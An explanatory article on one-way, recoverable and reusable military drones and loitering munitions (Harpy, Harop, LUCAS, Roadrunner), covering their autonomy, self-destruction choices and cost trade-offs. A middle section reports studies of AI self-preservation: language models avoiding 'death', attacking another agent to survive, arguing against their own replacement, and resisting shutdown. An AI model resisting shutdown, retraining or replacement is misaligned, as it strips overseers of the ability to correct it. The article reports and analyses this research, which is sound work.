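# Autonomous weapons that preserve themselves and one-way attack designs: what makes a military system persist or accept its own loss

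## One-way, recoverable and reusable weapons

Uncrewed weapons are machines that carry out attacks with nobody on board. Some release a bomb or missile and fly home, where a ground crew readies them for the next flight. Others have the explosive built in, so a successful attack destroys them as well. A few of these can return, but only if they have not attacked. Military writers call reusable aircraft attritable if they cost little enough for their owner to accept losing some.

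Everyday vocabulary blurs these differences. People call almost any drone that explodes on arrival a "kamikaze drone", and journalists often use "loitering munition" as a synonym. Drone Wars UK's *Small drones, big problem*, a commentary from a British group that monitors armed drones, classes loitering munitions as one kind of one-way attack drone and notes that many others do not loiter.

### From the missile to the reusable aircraft

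A cruise missile is a winged missile whose engine runs for the whole flight. Its launch crew gives it a target, and it flies there and explodes, so it isn't designed to land. The American Tomahawk cruises at about 880 km/h and has a range of about 1,600 km, so it spends less than two hours in the air.

A one-way attack drone does similar work with a slower and much cheaper aircraft. American engineers derived LUCAS (the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System) from Iran's Shahed-136. LUCAS flies toward its target and detonates on impact, according to Business Standard's *What is LUCAS?* (2026). Paul's *Inside LUCAS* (2026) gives it a range of about 800 km and up to 40 pounds of explosive. Its endurance is less certain: Gamereactor's *Avslørt*, an item on a Norwegian games site and so a weak source, gives up to six hours, with a top speed of 194 km/h. Flying 800 km at that speed takes a little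 over four hours, so six is at least plausible at a slower cruising speed.

A loitering munition waits over an area before it attacks. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the usual sequence. The crew launches the munition toward an area without choosing a particular target in advance. The munition circles there and searches, and once it has a target, it dives and tracks the target until impact. SIPRI lists a waiting time of ten minutes for the American Switchblade, which a soldier can carry in a backpack, and nine hours for the Israeli Harpy NG. Most models destroy themselves if they find no target.

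Most loitering munitions are lost when used, but some can apparently be recovered. The definition in Bard Drone Center's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) rules out recovery, whereas SIPRI treats it as varying by model, and Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* mentions munitions that can land inert and refuel for another flight. Teledyne FLIR, an American company, makes a recoverable munition called Rogue 1, which is small and rotor-driven, flies for about half an hour, and can land for reuse if its operator finds nothing to attack. Shephard Media's *Teledyne FLIR white paper provides guidance on reusable loitering munitions* (2025) reported that deliveries to US special operations forces and the Marine Corps had already begun. Teledyne FLIR's own paper, *Use It, Don't Lose It*, presents recoverable munitions as a strong alternative to one-way drones, a view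 that favors the company's product.

Gremlins, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 2016, is a good example of work on attritable aircraft. According to Bard Drone Center, it aimed to develop swarms of small drones that a crewed aircraft could launch and recover. DARPA wanted each drone to last for about twenty flights and to spend at least an hour on station 300 nautical miles from its launch point. The programme flew prototypes but did not produce an operational fleet. Drones of this kind are meant to retire after a certain number of flights, but their owner knows that enemy fire or accidents will destroy some of them sooner.

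Reusable combat aircraft are the furthest from one-way weapons. The Turkish Bayraktar TB2 carries its munitions under its wings, releases them and flies back. Barrie, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy*, list its endurance as 27 hours. They decline to use the phrase "kamikaze UAV" because uncrewed aircraft are normally designed to be recovered.

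A weapon's endurance is a poor guide to whether it is one-way, recoverable or reusable. A loitering munition that can fly for nine hours explodes at the end of its flight, while a Rogue 1 that finds nothing to attack lands within half an hour. Designers give a munition long endurance so that it can keep looking for a target.

### The Harpy and the Harop

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes the Harpy and the Harop, the two loitering munitions that writers on autonomous weapons most often compare. IAI developed the Harop from the Harpy, and the two differ mainly in what they can sense and how much they leave to an operator.

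The Harpy attacks air-defence radars. Before launch, its crew programs an area and the radio frequencies that count as a target. The munition flies there by itself and switches on a receiver that detects radar emissions. If a signal matches a stored frequency, the Harpy homes in on the source and explodes. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, add that if the radar goes silent during the attack, the Harpy breaks off and resumes circling. Nobody approves the individual strike. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), the maker's current sales brochure, calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". SIPRI's independent survey supports that description, though the brochure deserves some suspicion, especially in its claims of success in combat.

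Published figures for the Harpy's endurance range from two hours to nine. Bard Drone Center gives two hours for the original 1990 model and nine for the Harpy NG of 2016. Brookings gives two and a half hours, while Watts and Bode give nine for the "Harpy" without specifying a version. Different generations of the weapon probably account for most of the gap. Even two hours is much longer than an ordinary missile's flight. Brookings compares the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars and detonates about four and a half minutes after launch. Whoever fires a HARM has a fair idea of what is at the target. Over several hours, equipment and people move, and the Harpy may detect a matching radar signal in surroundings that nobody examined before launch.

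The Harop carries a daylight and infrared camera and a two-way data link, so it can attack targets that emit no radar signal. According to IAI's *HAROP* (2025), it can stay in the air for nine hours (Bard Drone Center and Brookings give the older figure of six), while an operator supervises it remotely and can abort the attack. Watts and Bode explain that the Harop flies to a holding area by itself, the operator directs it toward the target area and picks a target on the video image, and the munition then tracks that target and dives.

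SIPRI found that the Harop also has a fully autonomous mode, which its users seem to reserve for attacks on air defences, where it works much like a Harpy. IAI's brochure advertises man-in-the-loop attack alongside "autonomous platform operation", which could refer only to flying. Watts and Bode warn that public sources on such features are vague and sometimes contradictory, and that an advertised feature may never have reached a unit in the field. There is good evidence that the autonomous mode exists, but not of how often anyone uses it.

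It is even less clear whether the Harop can be recovered. According to DIMSE, an online database of Israeli arms exports, it can return to base and land if it has not engaged a target. SIPRI writes only that some larger loitering weapons "potentially" have this ability, and doesn't name the Harop. IAI's brochure lists the ability to abort but doesn't mention landing or reuse, which is odd if the feature exists, since buyers would presumably pay for it. The Harop is most safely classified as a loitering munition that is reported, but not confirmed, to be recoverable.

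The idea predates both weapons. Bard Drone Center starts its account with the Kettering Bug of the First World War, an uncrewed aircraft that crashed into its target with an explosive charge. In the mid-1970s the Pentagon planned cheap "harassment drones" that would orbit over radar sites and dive on any that transmitted. American enthusiasm faded, but West Germany and Israel continued the work, and its lasting result was the Harpy. Germany, Britain and the United States each tried to build their own autonomous loitering weapons but cancelled them, partly because of cost, technical trouble and unease about control. The US Air Force gave up its Low Cost Autonomous Attack System in the 2000s after judging the lack of human oversight too great a risk. Small munitions for infantry followed the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while Iran developed a separate line of long-range one-way drones.

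### What is in service in late 2026

The United States was late to adopt one-way attack drones but soon used them in combat. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced its first squadron of them in December 2025. Less than three months later, Simkins (2026), in *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*, reported their use in strikes on Iran. The drones, which reportedly cost $35,000 each, supplemented older weapons. According to Airforce Technology's *US CENTCOM confirms first combat use of LUCAS drones* (2026), the command's images of the same operation also showed Tomahawks and crewed jets.

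By October the US Army was working out how its own units would launch such drones at distant targets, including enemy warships (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries*). In November the manufacturer Machina won a $9 million contract to show that its robotic equipment can build LUCAS at remote locations (Altman, 2026, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*). Central Command has received more than 25,000 systems this year, according to an announcement in Seapower Magazine (*DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR*, 2026), but that total includes equipment for shooting drones down, so it is not a count of one-way weapons.

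Russia has used Iranian-designed Shaheds against Ukraine since 2022. Watts and Bode list Israel, Azerbaijan, India, Morocco and Turkey among the users of the Harop, and Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey among the users of the Harpy. IAI still says that several air forces operate the Harpy.

### Autonomy, function by function

Whether a weapon is one-way is independent of whether it is autonomous, so a person may still be steering a weapon that nobody expects back. SIPRI asks which functions a weapon performs by itself, instead of giving the whole weapon a single grade. The four functions that matter most are navigating to the area, searching for targets, selecting one, and carrying out the attack. A machine may handle only the navigation and leave the rest to people, and this division can change during a mission.

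| Weapon | Navigation | Search | Selection | Attack | Aircraft after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed-136 | Machine | None: the target is a preset location | People, before launch | Machine | Destroyed |
| Switchblade | Operator directs it | Operator, by video | Operator | Operator guides it in | Destroyed |
| Harpy | Machine | Machine | Machine, by preset frequencies | Machine | Destroyed |
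| Harop, operator mode | Machine to the holding area, then operator | Operator, by video | Operator | Machine dives; operator can abort | Destroyed |
| Bayraktar TB2 | Autopilot under an operator | Operator, by video | Operator | Operator releases a munition | Intact |

The first four weapons are all destroyed when they attack, but each divides the work differently between people and machine. The basic Shahed flies without an operator, using satellite and inertial guidance to reach a location that people picked beforehand. The Harpy also flies without an operator, but it selects which radar to hit. Calling both weapons "autonomous" obscures this difference, which is what most of the legal argument is about.

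When SIPRI counted, only four operational types of loitering munition could find, track and attack a target alone, all of them Israeli: the Harpy, the Harpy NG, the Harop and the Orbiter 1K. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, see a trend toward more autonomy in targeting, but observe that makers present many of these weapons as requiring an operator to authorise each strike. Barrie and colleagues wrote in 2021 that further technical work might eventually produce a reusable aircraft that selects and attacks targets with no human involvement.

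SIPRI divides machine decision-making into sensing, deciding and acting, and distinguishes two broad ways of deciding. A reactive system follows if–then rules. A landmine, the simplest case, detonates if the weight on it falls within a certain range. A deliberative system has a model of how the world works and a value function, which assigns numbers to outcomes, and it compares possible actions by the results it predicts. SIPRI's example is a long-range air-to-air missile that computes the quickest and most fuel-efficient route to its target. Such a system can cope with situations its designers did not foresee, but they still specify its goal.

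Reinforcement learning produces the decision rule by training. A program makes many attempts at a task, usually in simulation. At each step it receives a description of its situation, takes an action, and gets back a number, the reward, from a formula that its developers wrote. The rule that maps what it observes to what it does is its policy. The policy is close to random at first, and the training algorithm adjusts it over thousands or millions of attempts so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The algorithm aims to increase the total reward over a whole attempt, so training can produce a policy that takes a small penalty now for a larger reward later. Suppose a simulated drone has to learn to land, and the formula gives 100 points for a soft touchdown, subtracts 100 for a crash and subtracts one for every second in the air. Hovering loses points steadily and dropping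 too fast causes a crash, so training pushes the policy toward a fast but gentle descent that nobody programmed. By contrast, SIPRI describes the Harpy family as weapons that rank their targets by pre-programmed rules.

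## What it means for a machine to preserve or spend itself

A weapon's design determines whether it can come back. If it can, its disposition to persist is how it chooses between coming back and taking an action that destroys it. A weapon can have this disposition whether an engineer wrote its decision rule or training produced it.

Philosophers say that a glass has a disposition to shatter when struck, even while it sits untouched on a shelf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the simplest analysis, which is that an object is disposed to do something in a given condition if it would do it if that condition arose. For a weapon, the condition is a choice between an action that destroys it and one that doesn't.

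### Finding the indifference point

Suppose a recoverable munition has found a target. It can dive, which destroys it, or fly home and land. In simulation, a tester varies the target's value to the mission on a scale from 0 to 100 and keeps everything else the same, including the fuel left, the chance that the dive succeeds and the risk on the way home. The munition dives in 3 of 100 runs when the value is 20, in 50 when it is 40, and in 97 when it is 60. Its indifference point, the value at which it dives half the time, is 40. If another munition with the same airframe has an indifference point of 70, it has the stronger disposition to persist.

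Let *q*(*v*) be the share of runs in which the system takes the destructive action when the mission gains *v*. The indifference point is the value *v*\* at which *q*(*v*\*) = ½. A written rule such as "attack only targets worth more than 40" makes *q* jump from 0 to 1 at *v* = 40, while a learned policy may make it rise gradually.

There may also be no single point at which the choice switches. In an online essay, *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley defines a preference as a reliable choice and distinguishes two ways of lacking one. If an agent is indifferent between two options, any small improvement to either tips the choice. If a small improvement doesn't tip the choice, the agent has what he calls a preferential gap. A munition that dives about half the time at every value from 35 to 45 has a gap of this kind, and its tester should report a range.

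The test gives no number for some weapons. A Shahed in flight cannot land, so the people who designed and launched it have already made the choice. A munition that can choose to land but dives on every target, however minor, has an indifference point below the range tested.

Test results can also mislead. Packing material stops a fragile glass from breaking without making it less fragile, and philosophers call the packing a "mask". A safety interlock that prevented dives on a test range would also be a mask, because the munition would fly home in every run, whatever its software had selected. A "fink" changes the object itself at the moment of the test. An example is a device that makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. Software that loaded different settings whenever it detected a simulator would also be a fink.

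The nearest published experiment involves language models, not weapons. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had language models control a figure on a grid and told them to fetch treasure to the north within 20 steps. In one condition, the route crossed a poison zone, and the instructions warned that anyone who stepped in would "die soon". When the route was safe, nearly every model complied in all its runs. With the poison, compliance fell to 33% for four of the eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

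These numbers are weak evidence. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six runs per condition. One of the four models, GPT-4o-mini, scored only 50% on the safe route, so its drop may amount to a single run. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. The larger problem is that the experiment varied the danger but never the value of the treasure, so it gives no indifference point. Finding one would require raising the treasure's stated value step by step until half the runs entered the poison.

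It is also unclear why some models turned back. Those that always complied advanced about 6.7 squares on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, possibly because they died partway. If the poison kills them before they can reach the treasure, entering it achieves nothing, and even a machine that gave no weight to its own survival would turn back.

### Behaviour without a wish to live

A machine can preserve or spend itself without fearing destruction, or even representing it. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death for a learning agent as the point after which it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. The paper proves two results about an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly and maximises its expected future reward. If its rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that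 leads to certain death, provided some other action has a value above zero. If all its rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

The reason is that death ends the stream of rewards and so counts as zero, which is worse than a positive future and better than a negative one. Subtracting the same amount from every reward would normally leave an agent's choices unchanged, but here it can turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it. This can happen even if the agent has no explicit representation of death. No one could build this agent, since its calculations are uncomputable, and Martin and colleagues caution that real systems may behave differently. Still, the proof shows that an agent without a survival instinct can avoid destruction because of how its rewards are set.

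### Five things called self-preservation

Armour, a spare engine or a second flight computer makes an aircraft harder to destroy, but does not determine whether its software is designed to preserve it. A heavily armoured drone could still be programmed to dive into the first target it finds.

Designers can also write a protective rule, such as turning the aircraft back when its battery falls below a set charge. The rule applies whether or not survival helps the mission, and an engineer can find it by reading the code.

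A machine may protect itself as a means to a goal, because it usually can't finish its task if it is destroyed. Nobody has to program this behaviour, and it should disappear once survival no longer helps. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) argues that recent cases of AI agents resisting deactivation arose this way, because the agents were pursuing goals with tools and some awareness of their situation.

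Developers can instead reward survival for itself, for example by giving a point for every second in the air. A tester can distinguish this from survival as a means by removing the mission. A machine that protected itself only for the mission's sake then gains nothing by using fuel to stay intact, but a policy trained on a survival bonus may keep doing so. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes language models that researchers trained, using example texts rather than a reward, to treat their own continued operation as worth preserving. Faced with replacement, such a model argued that it would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The researchers tested the models in 36 scenarios, and a separate model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. One conversation scored 8 for open advocacy, although the model neither refused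 nor deceived anyone. This is evidence that training can instil arguments for survival, but not that the effect would carry over to flying an aircraft.

Resisting an operator's stop command is a separate behavior, and it need not involve protecting the machine. If a loitering munition in its final dive ignored an abort order because aborting would forfeit the target, it would be resisting its operator to complete an attack that destroys it. Thornley's 2024 journal article *The shutdown problem* describes the task of building an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by causing its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates Thornley's result as implying that agents will do this if they expect to do better by being shut down.

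Research on language models often combines several of these under one label. The scoring scale in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), for instance, uses "self-preservation" for resistance to shutdown, resistance to retraining, deception to avoid modification, and emotional appeals about the model's own existence. An engineer couldn't tell from a high score on such a scale what to change. If the cause is a written rule, the engineer can edit it, but if survival is a means to the goal, deleting a survival bonus won't change the behavior.

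Experiments have not resolved the question of cause either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies and rates their evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive. One, by Lynch and colleagues, tested 16 models in crisis scenarios where only a harmful act could preserve the goal. Some models reasoned about their value to the organisation rather than their own interest. The review concludes that such evidence cannot yet show whether models pursue survival as a means to a goal or follow simpler patterns triggered by the scenario.

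### Four kinds of self-destruction

People also use "self-destruction" for losses with different purposes. One way to sort them is to ask what change in the situation would make the loss pointless.

| Kind of loss | What it achieves | What would make it pointless |
|---|---|---|
| Being used up in an attack | The warhead reaches its target | A way to hit the target and keep the aircraft |
| Sacrifice for other units | Other aircraft, or people, survive | The others are already out of danger |
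| Fail-safe | No live munition is left uncontrolled | Another way to make the munition harmless |
| Denial of capture | The enemy has nothing to study or reuse | A landing on friendly ground |

A loitering munition that explodes after finding no target could be doing so as a fail-safe, to prevent capture, or both, and the explosion looks the same in each case. Alternatives to exploding may serve only one of these purposes. Disabling only the warhead may work as a fail-safe, but it leaves an intact aircraft for the enemy's engineers to study. Wiping the software may protect secrets while leaving a live warhead in a field.

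Sacrifice for other units is also easy to confuse with being used up in an attack. A drone that rams a missile to protect a crewed aircraft is lost in a collision, just as a one-way attack drone is. But if the crewed aircraft has already left, a drone built for sacrifice should break off because there is nobody to protect, while an attack drone with a valid target should continue.

### Hard cases

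Loitering munitions seem to combine self-preservation and self-destruction. If a Harpy could also steer around air defences while it circled, it would protect itself for hours and then destroy itself, with no change in its disposition. Without a target in view, it gains nothing by destroying itself, so continuing is better. Once a radar transmits, the gain from diving exceeds the indifference point. The munition survives in order to attack, but a tester who saw only the circling could easily think it had a strong disposition to persist.

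Interceptors that can land raise a different difficulty, because the same design may be lost in an attack or return from its mission. The American company Anduril unveiled its Roadrunner at the end of 2023. Rosenberg (2023) describes a vehicle with two turbojets that takes off and lands vertically, with an armed version, Roadrunner-M, for use against drones. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reports that one company video shows a Roadrunner hitting a large drone in mid-air and being lost, while another shows it returning to its launch point and landing on extending legs. Sandboxx's *Anduril's Roadrunner is a unique reusable missile interceptor* explains that Roadrunner-M can turn back if something else has already destroyed the target or if the target proves not to be hostile. An ordinary interceptor missile cannot be recalled. The US Navy announced in March 2025 that it intended to put Roadrunner-M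 on some destroyers, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, which has no performance figures for it.

Roadrunner-M therefore fits the definition of a recoverable munition. Its ability to land shows that a choice exists, but reveals little about where the indifference point lies. When the target is already gone, an attack gains nothing, so any system that gave even a little weight to its own loss would return. A cheap, slow drone heading for an empty field would be a harder and more informative test, because the interceptor might be worth more than whatever it saved. If an operator orders the return, the result reflects the operator's judgment as well as the software's behavior.

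A decoy's task is to be shot at, but the mission benefits from the enemy attention and ammunition it draws, not from its destruction. Dodging a missile is better than being hit by it, because the decoy can then draw another. Sturdy hardware is useful for the same reason. A decoy that hid from radar would survive but fail at its task, and one that crashed on its own would fail too. If a decoy accepts being hit when that is the only way to keep missiles off other aircraft, its loss is a sacrifice for other units.

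A reusable aircraft that abandons its mission to save fuel for the return is preserving itself in the everyday sense, but the cause could be a written rule or a calculation. Raising the value of the mission would show which. If the aircraft turns back at the same fuel level however important the target is, it is following a fixed reserve rule. If it flies on for a sufficiently valuable target, it is weighing its own loss against the mission, and the value at which it switches is its indifference point. When a crew can override the reserve rule, the software alone may have no indifference point, while the aircraft and crew together do.

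### The objection that machines have no dispositions

Saying that a machine has a disposition does not attribute a mind to it, since glass has dispositions too. But people do sometimes write about machines as if they had minds. In another of their experiments, Masumori and Ikegami left two agents with little energy and no food, so that one could gain energy only by killing the other. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of runs, but in only 17% after the experimenters added a sentence telling it that it was a player in a simulation game. They took the drop as a sign that the original attacks might reflect "genuine survival instincts". A more modest reading is that the model's choices depended heavily on how the instructions framed the situation. Reporting each rate with its framing gives the full result without claiming that the model has an instinct.

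In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1979) was willing to say that even thermostats have beliefs. Describing a machine's dispositions does not require going that far, but his practical reasons apply here too. An engineer who has a program's complete listing may still be unable to observe its current state, or may find a full simulation too slow. A general description can also cover situations beyond any finite set of simulations. McCarthy thought such descriptions were easiest to apply to machines whose structure is known, but most useful for machines whose structure is poorly understood. The structure of a trained policy is usually poorly understood, because its rule is spread over many numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

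Calling a machine "disposed" to do something is useful when it supports predictions across situations. If a munition rarely dives at a target value of 20 and almost always dives at 60, a tester can make a reasonable guess about 50 without running that test. But if a timer destroys the munition thirty minutes after launch, whatever its target is worth, an engineer can predict this from the timer setting alone. Calling that munition "disposed to self-destruct" is true, but it only repeats the setting.

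*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter standard, defining agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) calls this a functional definition, meaning it concerns what a system does and leaves open whether it has experiences. A thermostat doesn't meet the standard because it would keep switching as before if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, although its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change.

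Most trained policies also fail the test of adapting when their actions have different effects, because their rules are frozen when training ends. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but generally not the policy it produces. A tester can still measure a frozen policy's disposition to persist, but the measurement holds only while actions have roughly the effects they had in training. A drone trained where landing was safe may keep choosing to land after the enemy has mined the airstrip.

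## How cost and mission design decide whether a machine should return

Whether a machine is worth bringing home depends on what it costs, how often the enemy destroys it, and what each flight achieves. These numbers also help a designer decide where to set the indifference point, at which the machine's return and its loss are valued equally.

### Survival per sortie

A sortie is one flight by one aircraft. The probability that the aircraft survives it is

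P(survive) = 1 − P(hit) × P(destroyed, if hit).

Suppose air defences hit a drone on 10% of its sorties, and half of those hits destroy it. The loss rate is 0.10 × 0.50, or 5% per sortie, so the drone's survivability is 95%. Jammers and routes around known missile sites make a hit less likely, while armour and spare flight computers make a hit less likely to destroy the drone. Halving either probability cuts the loss rate to 2.5%, so a designer can choose whichever is cheaper to halve.

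If the loss rate is the same on every sortie, an aircraft flies an average of 1 ÷ (loss rate) sorties, including the one on which it is lost. At a 5% loss rate, the average is 20 sorties, but individual aircraft vary widely: about half the fleet is lost within 14 sorties, and 36% survives all 20. In a real war the loss rate changes, and it usually falls if the attacker destroys the defences.

*Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems Conceptualization and Key Players* (2024), from the US defence information centre DSIAC, places attritable aircraft on a spectrum between expendable and crewed ones. The US Air Force has since tried to be more exact, describing an attritable surveillance drone in an April 2026 notice to industry as one that could fly 100 missions and had a low-to-medium purchase cost, according to *MQ-9 Reaper replacement requirements stress a drone cheap enough to risk losing*,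 an article on the American defence news site TWZ.

A design life of a hundred missions is a poor guide to how many aircraft will reach it. At a loss rate of 1% per sortie, 37% of them would reach it. At 5%, fewer than 1% would, and the Air Force would have paid for durability it almost never used.

### A break-even example

Every figure in this example is invented. A one-way drone costs $50,000 and hits its target half the time, so each hit costs $100,000. A reusable aircraft hits its target on 80% of its sorties, and each sortie uses up $70,000 in weapons, fuel and maintenance. If the aircraft costs *C* and its loss rate is *L*, each hit costs

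(70,000 + *L* × *C*) ÷ 0.8.

This equals $100,000 when the expected loss per sortie, *L* × *C*, is $10,000, so the reusable aircraft is cheaper if its expected loss is below that. For an aircraft that costs $2 million, the break-even loss rate is 0.5%, or one aircraft in 200 sorties. For one that costs $200,000, it is 5%, or one in 20. The financial case for attritable aircraft is that an owner can accept ten times the loss rate at a tenth of the price.

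The result is sensitive to the hit rates because the $10,000 is the small difference between the $80,000 the owner can afford per sortie and the $70,000 it spends whether or not the aircraft survives. If the one-way drone hits 60% of the time instead of 50%, each hit costs about $83,000, and the reusable aircraft is more expensive even if none are shot down. If jamming cuts the one-way drone's hit rate to 25%, the break-even loss rates rise to 4.5% and 45%. An owner who is unsure of the hit rate by ten percentage points may not know which design is cheaper.

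### Independent evidence on reuse

The best independent comparison is *Comparing the Cost-Effectiveness of Expendable Versus Reusable Small Air Vehicles* (Hamilton, 2021), published by RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US military. It models two small jet drones that fly with strike aircraft as decoys or jammers. Both carry 60 pounds of equipment. The expendable one costs $364,000 and has a range of 470 nautical miles, while the reusable one costs about $496,000 and has a range of 1,200. Landing gear adds only 2% to cost and weight. Most of the cost difference comes from the larger airframe needed for the extra range.

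The reusable drone also needs people to collect it. Hamilton assumed a two-person crew with a truck, and included their pay for 30 years of peacetime readiness in the programme's cost even if they recovered only one drone. If the drones fly only one combat sortie in that time, the reusable type costs $2.5 million per sortie and the expendable type $1 million. The reusable type becomes cheaper after about five uses, because repairing a drone costs much less than replacing it.

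These figures assume that the enemy destroys 1% of the reusable drones per sortie. At a 25% loss rate, the reusable type still becomes cheaper after about eight uses. At 65%, the two types cost the same over a long campaign, and above that the expendable type is cheaper. Based on the two prices alone, the break-even rate would be 73%. Recovery and repair costs presumably account for the difference.

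Hamilton also tested a scenario in which losses start at 90% on the first day and fall steadily to 1% over two weeks. Using expendable drones first and switching to reusable ones later saved almost nothing, because the owner has already paid for the recovery crews and leaving them idle for a few days doesn't recoup much.

DARPA paid for the study while running its Gremlins programme, so it had an interest in the answer. Hamilton nevertheless found that recovering drones in mid-air with a C-130 transport aircraft, as Gremlins planned to do, was far more expensive than landing them, mainly because of the cost of owning the C-130. Because this result went against DARPA's interest, it makes the general finding in favour of reuse somewhat more credible.

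An earlier RAND study, which Hamilton wrote for the US Air Force in 2012, compared cruise missiles with a new bomber. It found that relying on missiles alone becomes too expensive in wars longer than about ten days. The Air Force buys bombers, so it had a stake in this conclusion too. The study predates one-way drones that cost a small fraction of what a cruise missile does, so its ten-day figure shouldn't be applied to them.

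Teledyne FLIR argues that recoverable munitions are often cheaper and more accurate than one-way drones, partly because soldiers can train with them repeatedly using inert payloads (The Washington Times, 2025). This claim needs independent confirmation because the newspaper's account includes no prices or loss rates, and its example is the company's own Rogue 1.

Hamilton's study supports this claim only indirectly. The drones he studied jam radars or act as decoys and can fly again after a successful mission, whereas a recoverable munition can fly again only if it hasn't attacked. He also found that at an empty weight of about 10 pounds, expendable drones stay cheaper even if they fly often. Munitions that soldiers carry on their backs are much closer to that weight than to the 130-pound jet in his study.

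The value of recovery depends on how often operators find nothing to attack. In another invented case, operators make 100 launches and find a target on 50 of them. With one-way munitions that destroy themselves when the search fails, they lose all 100. With recoverable munitions, they lose 50 in attacks and five more if a tenth of the others crash on the way back. Ignoring the cost of recovery, the recoverable type would be worth buying at up to about 1.8 times the price of the one-way type. If operators find targets on 90 launches, they lose 91 recoverable munitions, and the recoverable type is worth buying only if it costs no more than about 10% extra. The company's argument is therefore plausible for patrols that often end without an attack, but weak for units that launch only after a scout has found the target.

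### What the price leaves out

A return flight takes fuel that could have carried the aircraft further. A drone with a range of 1,000 km can strike a target 1,000 km away if it doesn't have to return. If it must return with a tenth of its fuel in reserve, its reach falls to 450 km. An hour of circling over the target at 200 km/h reduces that to 350 km.

The mission can decide whether a drone should return, as LUCAS shows. FlightGlobal's *New low-cost US attack drone offers strike range of over 400nm* describes it as capable of taking off and landing by itself, and its manufacturer also sells a version as a target for air-defence practice. LUCAS has a range of 804 km, so if it had to fly home it could go no further than 402 km from its launch point, even with no reserve. For a strike deep inside enemy territory, planners would give up half its reach to save an airframe that costs less than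 many guided bombs.

Protection adds weight and cost, and it is a better investment on an expensive aircraft than on a cheap one. Suppose $100,000 of jamming equipment cuts any aircraft's loss rate by a fifth. On a $2 million aircraft with a loss rate of 1%, the equipment lowers the expected loss per sortie from $20,000 to $16,800. On a $200,000 aircraft with a loss rate of 5%, it raises the expected loss from $10,000 to $12,000, because each loss now destroys $300,000 of equipment. A designer of cheap aircraft may therefore have good reason to leave them unprotected.

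A returning aircraft brings back its recordings, which may show what it hit and which radars tracked it. A one-way drone can transmit some of this in flight, but jamming may block the signal, and any data it hasn't sent is lost when it is destroyed. Its wreckage can also give the enemy technology to study.

A drone that never reaches its target may still be useful if the enemy spends more to stop it than it cost. Small Wars Journal's *The MQ-9 Gets Cheaper Teeth* (2026) puts the cost of a Shahed at roughly $30,000. A PAC-3, the interceptor missile of the American Patriot system, costs at least $4 million according to FlightGlobal, about as much as 130 Shaheds. But the same Small Wars Journal article reports that an MQ-9 Reaper, a large reusable American drone, shot down aerial targets in a demonstration with guided rockets that cost $25,000 to $40,000. General Atomics announced the result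 and has an obvious interest in it, since it makes the Reaper. If the rockets work as well in combat, most of the attacker's financial advantage disappears.

Production rate can matter more than any of these prices. If a factory delivers five reusable aircraft a month and the enemy destroys 1% per sortie, the force can fly 500 sorties a month without shrinking. At a 5% loss rate, it can fly only 100. A force of one-way drones can fly one sortie for each drone its factories deliver. FlightGlobal reports that Russia's plant at Yelabuga makes up to 5,500 Gerans (the Russian version of the Shahed) a month. Patriot's makers deliver about 600 PAC-3 missiles a year. Even if every missile hit, a defender using only PAC-3s against these drones would run out within weeks.

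### Prices and losses since 2025

Published prices for the LUCAS drone range from $10,000 to $55,000. FlightGlobal takes this full range from a Pentagon fact sheet of March 2026. CNA's *US debuts LUCAS kamikaze drone in Iran after fast-tracked Pentagon procurement* gives about $35,000, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to mass produce attack drone used in Iran war* gives about $55,000. The reports don't explain the differences, though different payloads or order sizes could account for some of them. The Pentagon has reason to stress the lower end because it is both buying and promoting the drone.

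Five manufacturers can each build about 300 Lucas drones a month, according to a former official cited by Jacobs in *US military deploys low-cost "Lucas" drone built from reverse-engineered Iranian tech*. Their combined output of 1,500 a month is a little over a quarter of that attributed to Yelabuga. The Marine Corps had ordered around 6,000 for the Pacific before the war with Iran diverted them to the Middle East. Replacing them would take about four months at full production.

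Hit rates for these drones are much harder to establish. Officials credited LUCAS with contributing to an 83% fall in Iranian drone attacks early in the war, Jacobs reports. But American and Israeli forces were striking Iran with many other weapons at the same time, and Iran may also have been saving its drones, so the fall doesn't show what share of LUCAS drones reached their targets. In the war in Ukraine, too, a production figure for Gerans is easier to find than a trustworthy hit rate. Both sides have reasons to distort such numbers, since the defender wants to report interceptions and the attacker wants to report damage.

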